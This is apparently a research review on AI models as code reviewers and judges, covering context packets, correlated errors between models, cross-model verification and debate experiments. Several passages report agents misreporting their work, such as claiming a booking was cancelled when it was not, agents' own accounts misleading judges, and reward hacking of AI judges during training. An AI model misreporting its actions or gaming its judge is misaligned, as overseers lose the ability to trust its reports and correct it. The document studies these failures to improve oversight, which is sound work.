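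Adding the third type of code to the best pair lowered the score. In one example, a call passed "http" in a branch that handled TLS, the protocol for encrypted connections. The reviewer reported this when given the pair, but not when also given definitions and uses. Sun and colleagues conclude that extra context can distract a model, but the results are better evidence that additional code stops helping than that it does harm. The overall drop is only about 10 cases out of 1,438, and with a shorter prompt all three types together did slightly better than the pair (24.7% against 24.4%).

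The reviewer with no surrounding code also found issues that the better-informed one missed. Merging their comments raised the success rate to 28.0%, with 7.2 comments per change. A merged list can't score lower than either of its parts, and the first five comments alone scored 26.7%. Sun and colleagues dropped comments that led to no revision or repeated an earlier one, which cut the list to 3.4 comments without losing a match. So a developer who can run two reviews could provide the surrounding code for only one of them, although a second informed review might also have found new issues.

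Automatic retrieval often picks the wrong code. An error analysis in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review with whole repositories, found that when a text search supplied unrelated code, the reviewer did about as well as it did with no retrieved code. The reviewer reliably caught only problems visible in the change itself, such as spelling and style. The analysis favors agents that look up code when they need it.

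### The record of actions

An agent's final reply doesn't reliably show what it did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report gives a total of $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. A judge needs to see both the report and the retrieved data to find the discrepancy.

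Sanayei and colleagues' judge, Sauron, searches the final files and the record with small queries instead of reading everything. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, they varied the judge's access on 860 decisions about whether an agent had met a requirement. F1 measures how well the judge identifies unmet requirements.

| Access to the record | F1 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the final state and reply | 0.81 | 1.0 |
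| On request | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Entire record in context | 0.97 | 3.0 |

Access to the record helped the judge a lot, but having all of it in context hardly helped further. How much the record helped depends on the sample, which includes many faults that the researchers planted in the record itself, such as a deleted tool call. On 100 ordinary episodes, Gandalf, a rival judge, scored 0.92 without any record, close to Sauron's 0.96, because the final files and reply often show what an agent did.

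The same study gives the clearest evidence that judges raise false alarms when they don't have the record. It tested two existing judges, with and without the record, on 637 pairs of episodes, each with a faulty version and a clean one.

| Judge | Faults detected (%) | False alarms on clean versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, no record | 52 | 43 |
| Gandalf, full record | 74 | 7 |
| Autorubric, no record | 51 | 68 |
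| Autorubric, full record | 84 | 13 |
| Sauron, record on request | 97 | 2 |

Both judges detected more faults when they had the record, and their false alarms fell by more than their detections rose. A judge that has to decide whether an agent made a certain call, but can't see the calls, will probably conclude wrongly that many honest agents didn't make it.

A reviewer with the full record still needs access to the result. When the final state contradicted what the agent had reported, Gandalf flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones, even with the full record. Sauron did much better on these cases because it compares the agent's report with the final state. Zhang and colleagues go further and rely on the final state when it conflicts with the conversation, since an agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it.

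Once Sauron had the evidence, most of its disagreements with human graders were about what the requirements meant. In 48 of 65 cases it read a requirement more strictly than they did. For example, it rejected "next billing May 22" because the requirement also gave the year. A reviewer can't settle that kind of question by reading more of the record, but it could if it knew what the user cared about.

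### What a summary leaves out

Developers are tempted to send the reviewer a summary when the record is long. Suppose the author tested the working-day function on one week, from Monday to Sunday. The function returned 5, which is correct because the day it skipped was a Sunday. The summary "tests passed" would be true, but the reviewer needs the exact call to see that no test ended on a weekday.

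In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured this kind of loss by taking cases that judges had got right with the original record and showing the same judges a reduced version. The judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when one higher-level action replaced several steps, 30.9% when a call to another agent hid part of the work, and 20.3% when a marker replaced earlier history. The figures combine seven models, four benchmarks and four ways of prompting the judge. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but reversed 5.2% of those that had stayed correct.

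When judges had to cite evidence before deciding, they lost 34.5% of their correct verdicts in the first condition, but in most of these cases they gave no verdict. Only 10.6% of the original verdicts became wrong. Judges that answered directly lost 16.4%, and almost all of those became wrong. It is usually better for a reviewer to admit that the evidence is missing than to guess.

Some of the loss also comes from ordinary inconsistency. In a follow-up with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli tried three ways of recovering lost verdicts.

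| What the judge received on a second attempt | Lost verdicts recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| The same reduced record | 23–33 |
| The names of the actions in order, without inputs or results | 34–54 |
| The exact missing steps | 74–83 |

Asking again, with no new information, recovered about a quarter of the lost verdicts. The rest of the table still supports showing the reviewer exact records rather than outlines, because including the inputs and results made a large difference.

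Letting judges request missing steps worked less well here than it did for Sauron. These judges still lost 18% to 25% of their correct verdicts, slightly more than judges that answered directly. The comparison is rough because the two groups started from different sets of correct verdicts. But a judge has to detect that something is missing before it can request it, so it makes sense to include the most important results from the start.

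### Shared memory and the author's reasoning

An experiment on 3D graphics comes closest to comparing a reviewer that has the author's history with one that doesn't. In *VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes programs that edit a scene until it matches a goal image. After each attempt, a verifier compares the current image with the goal and suggests changes. The agent normally keeps its 24 most recent messages, while the verifier starts afresh each time with only the current comparison. Ma and colleagues changed one part of this arrangement at a time on 280 tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, and measured how far the final image was from the goal.

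| Change | Increase in image-similarity error | Increase in pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Author and verifier share one memory | 12.7% | 23.7% |
| No verifier | 6.6% | 28.2% |
| Author keeps only 3 recent messages | 48.5% | 79.0% |

The author evidently needs its history, but sharing that history with the verifier made the results worse. On average, the shared-memory system did about as badly as the one with no verifier. The declines in performance from sharing are statistically significant, but the average declines from removing the verifier could be due to chance.

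The experiment supports giving the verifier a separate context, but with reservations. It measured the finished image, not whether the verifier's criticisms were right. Sharing memory also changed what the author read, so the harm may have come from its effect on the author. The shared memory contained actions and results as well as reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing reasoning.

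*Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that an agent's account of its work can mislead a judge even when the agent's actions stay the same. A judge can most safely use such an account as a list of claims to check. Sauron similarly checks its own findings with a separate model call that receives only a claim and the passage that should support it. Removing this check lowered F1 by 0.03. However, Sanayei and colleagues compared it only with having no check, not with a checker that could also read the reasoning behind the claim, so the benefit of isolating the checker is still an assumption.

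Without the author's reasoning, the reviewer may not understand an odd-looking choice. If the explanation is a real constraint, such as how the payroll system handles holidays, it belongs with the task, where the reviewer can compare it with what the user said. If it is only the author's belief, such as the idea that `range` covers the whole period, the reviewer is better off reaching its own conclusion.

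### A packet for the working-day function

For the running example, the reviewer might receive the following in a new session. The names of the neighboring functions are made up.

```text
TASK, IN THE USER'S WORDS
"Count the working days between two dates, including both
the first day and the last."
"Payroll subtracts public holidays separately."
```

WORK UNDER REVIEW
The full code of working_days(start, end)

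NEARBY CODE
monthly_pay(), which calls it
leave_days(), a similar function from the same commit

TESTS ALREADY RUN
working_days(date(2026, 12, 7), date(2026, 12, 13)) returned 5

AVAILABLE ON REQUEST
The repository, the full command log, and a place to run code

INSTRUCTIONS
Report only errors that break the task or would cause a fault.
Accept any correct approach. Give evidence for each finding.
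If you cannot check a requirement, list it as unchecked.
```

The reviewer doesn't see the author's plan, its explanation of `range`, the user's "looks good" or the name of the model that wrote the code. Some of these choices are better supported than others.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Include the user's requirements | The rules test by Zhang and colleagues, and the small test on code by Asada and colleagues |
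| Quote the user instead of paraphrasing | Argument alone; Sheshanarayana and Goli tested exact wording only for records of actions |
| Include calling code and a similar function | Sun and colleagues, who found small gains from similar code and from places that use the names in the change |
| Show the exact test and its result | Sanayei and colleagues; Sheshanarayana and Goli |
| Keep the full log and repository available on request | Sanayei and colleagues; *AACR-Bench* |
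| Say what counts as an error | The writing principles tested by Zhang and colleagues |
| Allow "unchecked" as an answer | Argument alone |
| Leave out the author's plan and explanations | *Gaming the Judge*, and indirectly Ma and colleagues |
| Leave out the user's approval | Argument alone |
| Leave out the author's name | Argument alone; labels shift ratings slightly, but their effect on accuracy is unknown |

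With this packet, the reviewer has no reason to report the missing holidays. It can also see that the only test ended on a Sunday, try Monday to Friday, and get 4 when the correct answer under the user's instructions is 5.

An ordinary program should copy the user's messages from the conversation into the packet, because an author that has forgotten or misread a requirement will probably leave it out. The program will occasionally include a "looks good" from the user, which seems less harmful than losing a requirement, but this too rests on argument rather than evidence.

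## How independent a second model is

Even a well-chosen packet can't correct something the reviewer has learned wrongly. Suppose a model treats Python's `range` as including its last number. It would write the working-day function with a loop that skips the last day. A new session with the same weights would probably miss the error, though another company's model might catch it.

Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors both found, divided by the number found by either. Two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 overlapped by 52%, and a fresh session overlapped with a self-review by 60%. Removing the history therefore had no visible effect on which errors Claude found. Fresh Claude sessions overlapped less with GPT-5.4 (46%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (37%). Some of the gap with Flash arises because Flash found fewer errors.

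### What shared misses cost

Say two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a program. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. If the misses have a correlation of *r*, both miss

0.09 + 0.21*r*,

where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7. That comes to 14% at *r* = 0.25 and 25% at *r* = 0.77. At *r* = 1 it is 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

The two middle values were measured on different tasks, neither of which was review, so they only illustrate the range. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 when open models judged whether statements were true. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasts of real events.

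Song's counts give a rough estimate of the correlation between two actual reviewers' misses. Of the 150 planted errors, a fresh Claude review of each file found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, so the correlation is about 0.31.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to correct for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a score called CAPA:

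CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their answers were otherwise unrelated. For example, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

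Goel and colleagues had nine judges, all models from 2024, grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the study controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. Shared errors could produce this pattern without favoritism, because a judge with no answer key will pass a wrong answer that it would also give. The study also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

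*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) corrects for accuracy by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

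Two models from the same developer agreed 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than developer, and two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. Models from different companies may also not be different models. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

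These percentages can't be used in the formula above because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A developer who wants a second reviewer needs to know how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement between accurate models may also come from errors in the answer key.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge the same claims, and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. To compare families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual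 pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related. The models ran with reasoning switched off, and reviewers that reason at length may behave differently.

The forecasting figure is the hardest to interpret because the models' errors would correlate even if their forecasts had nothing in common. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events and defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two models' errors on an event contain the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

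Two more studies compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 recent models on a mix of easier benchmarks and on the harder MMLU-Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The last column of the table applies the formula to two reviewers that each miss 30%, first from the same family and then from different families.

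| Study | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both would miss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier mix | 0.53 | 0.46 | 20 → 19 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 17 → 17 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 20 → 16 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 | 17 → 14 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, other probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 | 18 → 16 |

By this arithmetic, choosing a second model from a different family lowers the share of errors both reviewers miss by at most 4 percentage points. Using a different model instead of the same one twice may matter more. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model, and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In the example, that lower correlation would cut the share from 26% to 18%.

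Some mistakes will remain whichever second model is chosen. When Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition math problems, every model failed on the same 17, more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same kind of clustering in 48 programs that coding agents had written to one specification. The programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The same few kinds of bug recurred across different agents and programming languages.

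Models' errors are correlated partly because some items are hard, and a hard item is likely to be missed by two models even if they share no training data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to separate the effect of difficulty from other causes, using sentence pairs that 100 people had each labeled. Nine judges from seven model families had a mean error correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about two independent votes. Differences in difficulty, estimated from how much the people disagreed, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard.

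### Tests of same-model and cross-model review

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, with 37 open models on nine benchmarks. A verifier marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points.

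Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family and smallest when a model verified its own answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. But the comparison doesn't separate how different the two models are from how skilled the solver is. A strong model that checks itself must find mistakes on problems that were hard for it, while its average across other families includes mistakes by much weaker models, which are easier to spot. Roytburg and colleagues corrected for a similar selection problem in self-preference.

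Strong reasoning models may also find few errors when they review their own work, because they have already checked it while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found signs of checking in 96% of Qwen3's original solutions, compared with 1–2% of Llama 3's. Math and logic answers gained more from verification than factual ones. A verifier can check a finished Sudoku without being able to solve it, but to check a factual answer it usually has to know the fact already.

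*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each model then reviewed both sets. Reviewers received the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and they had to return a final program. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests.

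| Written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| Codex | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's failing programs and broke 5 working ones. Codex fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with a faulty rewrite. Cross-model pairs averaged 86.2%, slightly below the 87.9% for same-model pairs, but they should have scored higher if using a different model were an advantage in itself. Claude was the better reviewer of both sets of programs. It was also the better author, since its unreviewed programs passed more often than Codex's did after Claude's review, at about half the cost.

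Xiang and colleagues' design probably exaggerates both the harm and the benefit of review. A reviewer that must return a program can break a working one, while a reviewer that only lists findings can't. At least one of the fixes only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program. The study also covered only one pair of models.

Song's experiment covers reviewers that list errors. With only the file and the same instructions, they had the following F1 scores, in percent.

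| Reviewer | All files | Code | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the files | 28.6 | 40.7 | 24.5 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 40.7 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 23.4 | 38.1 | 25.6 |

None of the overall differences between Claude and the other models is significant. Claude did better on code and the others did better on tutorials, but Song didn't test these differences, and each category has only ten files.

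A second model helped more when its review was added to the first model's. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7% (*p* = 0.006). This gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different one, since it found 64 errors by itself in the run used for this comparison, while Claude found 56, 37 and 29 in its three runs. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4 points and could be due to chance.

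In a small test from August 2026, the blogger clementzach had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite review their own and each other's solutions to about 400 short Python problems. The odds of catching a real bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code. The same share of programs failed at the end either way, because reviews rarely turned a failing program into a working one.

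### When a weaker outsider is worth less

If two reviewers have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two reviewers together never miss a larger share of errors than the better one misses alone. If the first reviewer misses 30% of errors, adding a fully independent reviewer that misses 40% leaves 12% undetected. Adding one that misses 10% leaves at most 10% undetected, even if the first reviewer misses all of those errors too. The stronger reviewer is therefore the better choice here, however similar it is to the first.

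The result changes if the alternative is another session of the same model. With Chen's correlation of 0.80, two sessions that each miss 30% of errors would jointly miss 26%. A different model with a correlation of 0.42 would be at least as useful as the second session if it missed no more than about 54% of errors. So a fairly weak model can be worth adding as a second reviewer even if it would be a poor replacement for the first.

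This calculation ignores false positives, and a different model adds some of its own. Song estimated that 9% of the other models' false positives came from gaps in their knowledge, most often a claim that a real tool or feature didn't exist. Voting among different models can also reduce accuracy, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Across all 455 groups of three models in Chen's test, a majority vote on the harder benchmark scored 10 points lower on average than the group's best member. But when the models were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models scored 2.7 points higher than a vote among three answers from the best one.

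Gorbett and colleagues also found that reading verdicts from probes instead of text answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate, and the correlation between the models' errors didn't fall.

A model's skill as a reviewer depends on the task, so an overall ranking of models isn't enough to choose a reviewer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models decide whether a piece of work met a stated requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on research reports (94.7% balanced accuracy against 91.4%) but less accurate on coding sessions (86.5% against 89.4%).

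A developer with a set of known errors can run the candidate reviewers on it and count the errors that both models in each pair miss. For developers without such a set, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger, they share an error, which the developer can detect without an answer key. But two models will pass this check if they both accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

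## When opposed arguments improve a judge's verdict

Two reviewers that make different mistakes can catch more errors than one reviewer can, but when they disagree, someone has to decide which is right. In a judged debate, the judge decides. In early experiments, arguments helped the judge when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden from the judge. Newer experiments help explain the mixed results, and some researchers now train models on the judge's verdicts.

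### A critic that classifies better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on problems that both could read in full. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning about patterns in colored grids. The proposer and critic used the same model, and the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution, so it was never assigned a wrong answer to defend.

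In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1, which gives "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts equal weight. In the other two, it made no significant difference. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as under consultancy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added math problems in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table shows macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models. In the "answer only" column, the judge saw the problem and the solution without any defense or criticism.

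| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
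| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, but it clearly beat the answer-only judge, the closest match to a reviewer with a fresh context, in only four. With gpt-oss on math, debate scored 6 points higher than consultancy only because the proposer's defense of its own answer made the judge worse. All three math judges did worse after a one-sided defense than with the answer alone.

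Debate's gains over consultancy appear in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, as well as in macro-F1. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in the two puzzle pairings and in the larger Qwen pairing on code, and by about 6 points in the two math pairings where debate beat consultancy. The second measure matters because, as a commenter on the update objected, macro-F1 favors a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, even if it is guessing. That objection is sound in principle, since consultancy pushes judges toward agreeing with the proposer. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain on code fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the consultancy judge improved.

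Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the answer-only judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Every debater, including those that didn't help, was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone isn't enough.

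For the working-day function, a judge that checks would test the critic's claim about the last day by tracing the loop from Monday to Friday and counting four passes. A judge that doesn't check might write that the critic raised a concern about the end date and that the proposer's answer seems reasonable. Elasky and colleagues looked for signs of checking in transcripts where the verdict was right. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge checked in 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. These judges seem to have left the checking to the critic, much as agents in teams leave problems to one another.

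Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether failing just one is enough to spoil a debate. It also leaves some doubt about how much the successful judges added, because their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging is "rubber stamping". Part of the drop in recall must come from the difficulty of the problems, since a good critic mostly goes wrong on hard ones.

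If a judge only reproduces the critic's verdict, a developer who trusts the critic could drop the judge. A judge is most valuable when the critic may be trying to mislead it, but nothing in this experiment rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. The same commenter called the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial.

### One critique instead of a debate

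Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the original three successful pairings. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a developer can get it by having one model review the answer and passing both the answer and the review to a judge. This is a fresh-context review followed by a separate decision, and it takes less compute than a full debate.

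Extra computation alone also doesn't explain the critic's benefit. When Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant on code, consultancy still did worse than debate. A critic can give the judge a specific input on which the program fails, while a second consultant adds another defense.

The results in the table are a reason to test a critic before adding it. A developer can take a set of answers whose correctness is known, have the critic and the judge classify them separately, and add the critic only if it is more accurate than the judge. The test should also include cases where the critic is wrong, to check whether the judge detects the error. In this experiment the critic and the judge always came from the same family, so they may have shared weaknesses that a different critic wouldn't have.

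### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge of factual claims often has an opinion before anyone argues. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can change such opinions when they are wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

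After a debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). In consultancy, where the judge could ask questions, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The percentages match 38 and 53 right answers out of 92, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than chance. The judges also began below 50%, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the topic. If the debate had only led every judge to guess at random, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points.

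Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them discuss the debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before people read a debate and 62.5% afterwards, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. In another condition, reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after a group discussion it was 62.2%. This fits the results on peer debate, where much of the gain comes from taking a vote among separate answers.

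The model judges started with much higher accuracy. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, when the researchers did not assign them an opinion.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
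| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

Two other small open models also lost accuracy, though not significantly. The title is a little misleading. Most of the models failed to improve because they already knew the answers, and after the debate all five larger models were still far more accurate than the people. When a judge already knows the fact, a debate mainly adds a well-written argument for the false statement.

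Carro and colleagues also gave the models a false belief through the system prompt. Debate made some of these judges more accurate and others less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that kept the false answer may have been following the first instruction.

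### Why model judges did better on contested claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that debate helped model judges. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the human judges were 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views of the pandemic.

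Debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues without an opponent, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% of their final answers were right. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

Among model judges, Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7% accuracy after debates, 19 points more than after consultancy. GPT-4o reached 69.8%, or 77% to 79% when its prompt included the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants. Rahman and colleagues don't explain why imitating a particular person would make a judge more accurate.

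The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare debate with different baselines. Rahman and colleagues compare model judges after debate with the same judges after consultancy, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Carro and colleagues compare each judge's answer after debate with its answer before. A judge can do much better with debate than with an unreliable consultant and still do no better than it would alone.

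The debaters also had different material. Rahman and colleagues gave theirs reference sources to cite, so the judge could learn something new from a debate. The debaters in the newer study had no special access to the truth, and their judges had probably seen most of the facts in training. Carro and colleagues similarly explain the contrast with the hidden-text experiments, where the judges' accuracy began close to chance and they had much more to learn.

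Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them, though they call the idea tentative because they didn't vary the gap in ability directly. It would explain why GPT-5.2 gained and Gemma-3-4B lost. It explains Claude Sonnet 4 less well, unless that model was too close to the debaters in ability. Whether the debate contains information that the judge lacks seems to explain more of the results.

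### When the adviser is usually right

Consultants in these experiments are wrong half the time, but a real assistant is usually right, and its users know it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated that situation with 192 people and questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each of four two-choice questions, a person gave an answer, consulted an OpenAI model from 2023, and could then revise the answer. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, but people knew only that it was usually right.

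People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them less willing to follow the model. On average, someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 74% after reading both arguments, and to 83% without reading them. Participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher (73% against 69%), and their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

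Opposing arguments can correct an adviser only on the questions it gets wrong. As in peer debate, when most first answers are right, even a small loss of accuracy on those questions can outweigh the corrections.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants research a model's longer answers online, and the participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Looking for outside evidence doesn't make a judge independent if the adviser's answer determines what the judge looks for.

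### Training against a critic

When a judge's verdict serves as a reward, its mistakes do more harm, because the model being trained learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Exploiting the judge's errors to get more reward, instead of doing the task better, is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests whether a critic can prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model supplies the reward.

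A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on hard competition-style math. It played both the generator, which wrote solutions, and the critic, which argued against them. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favored the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The baseline had no critic, and a third version used the true answers as the reward.

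| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

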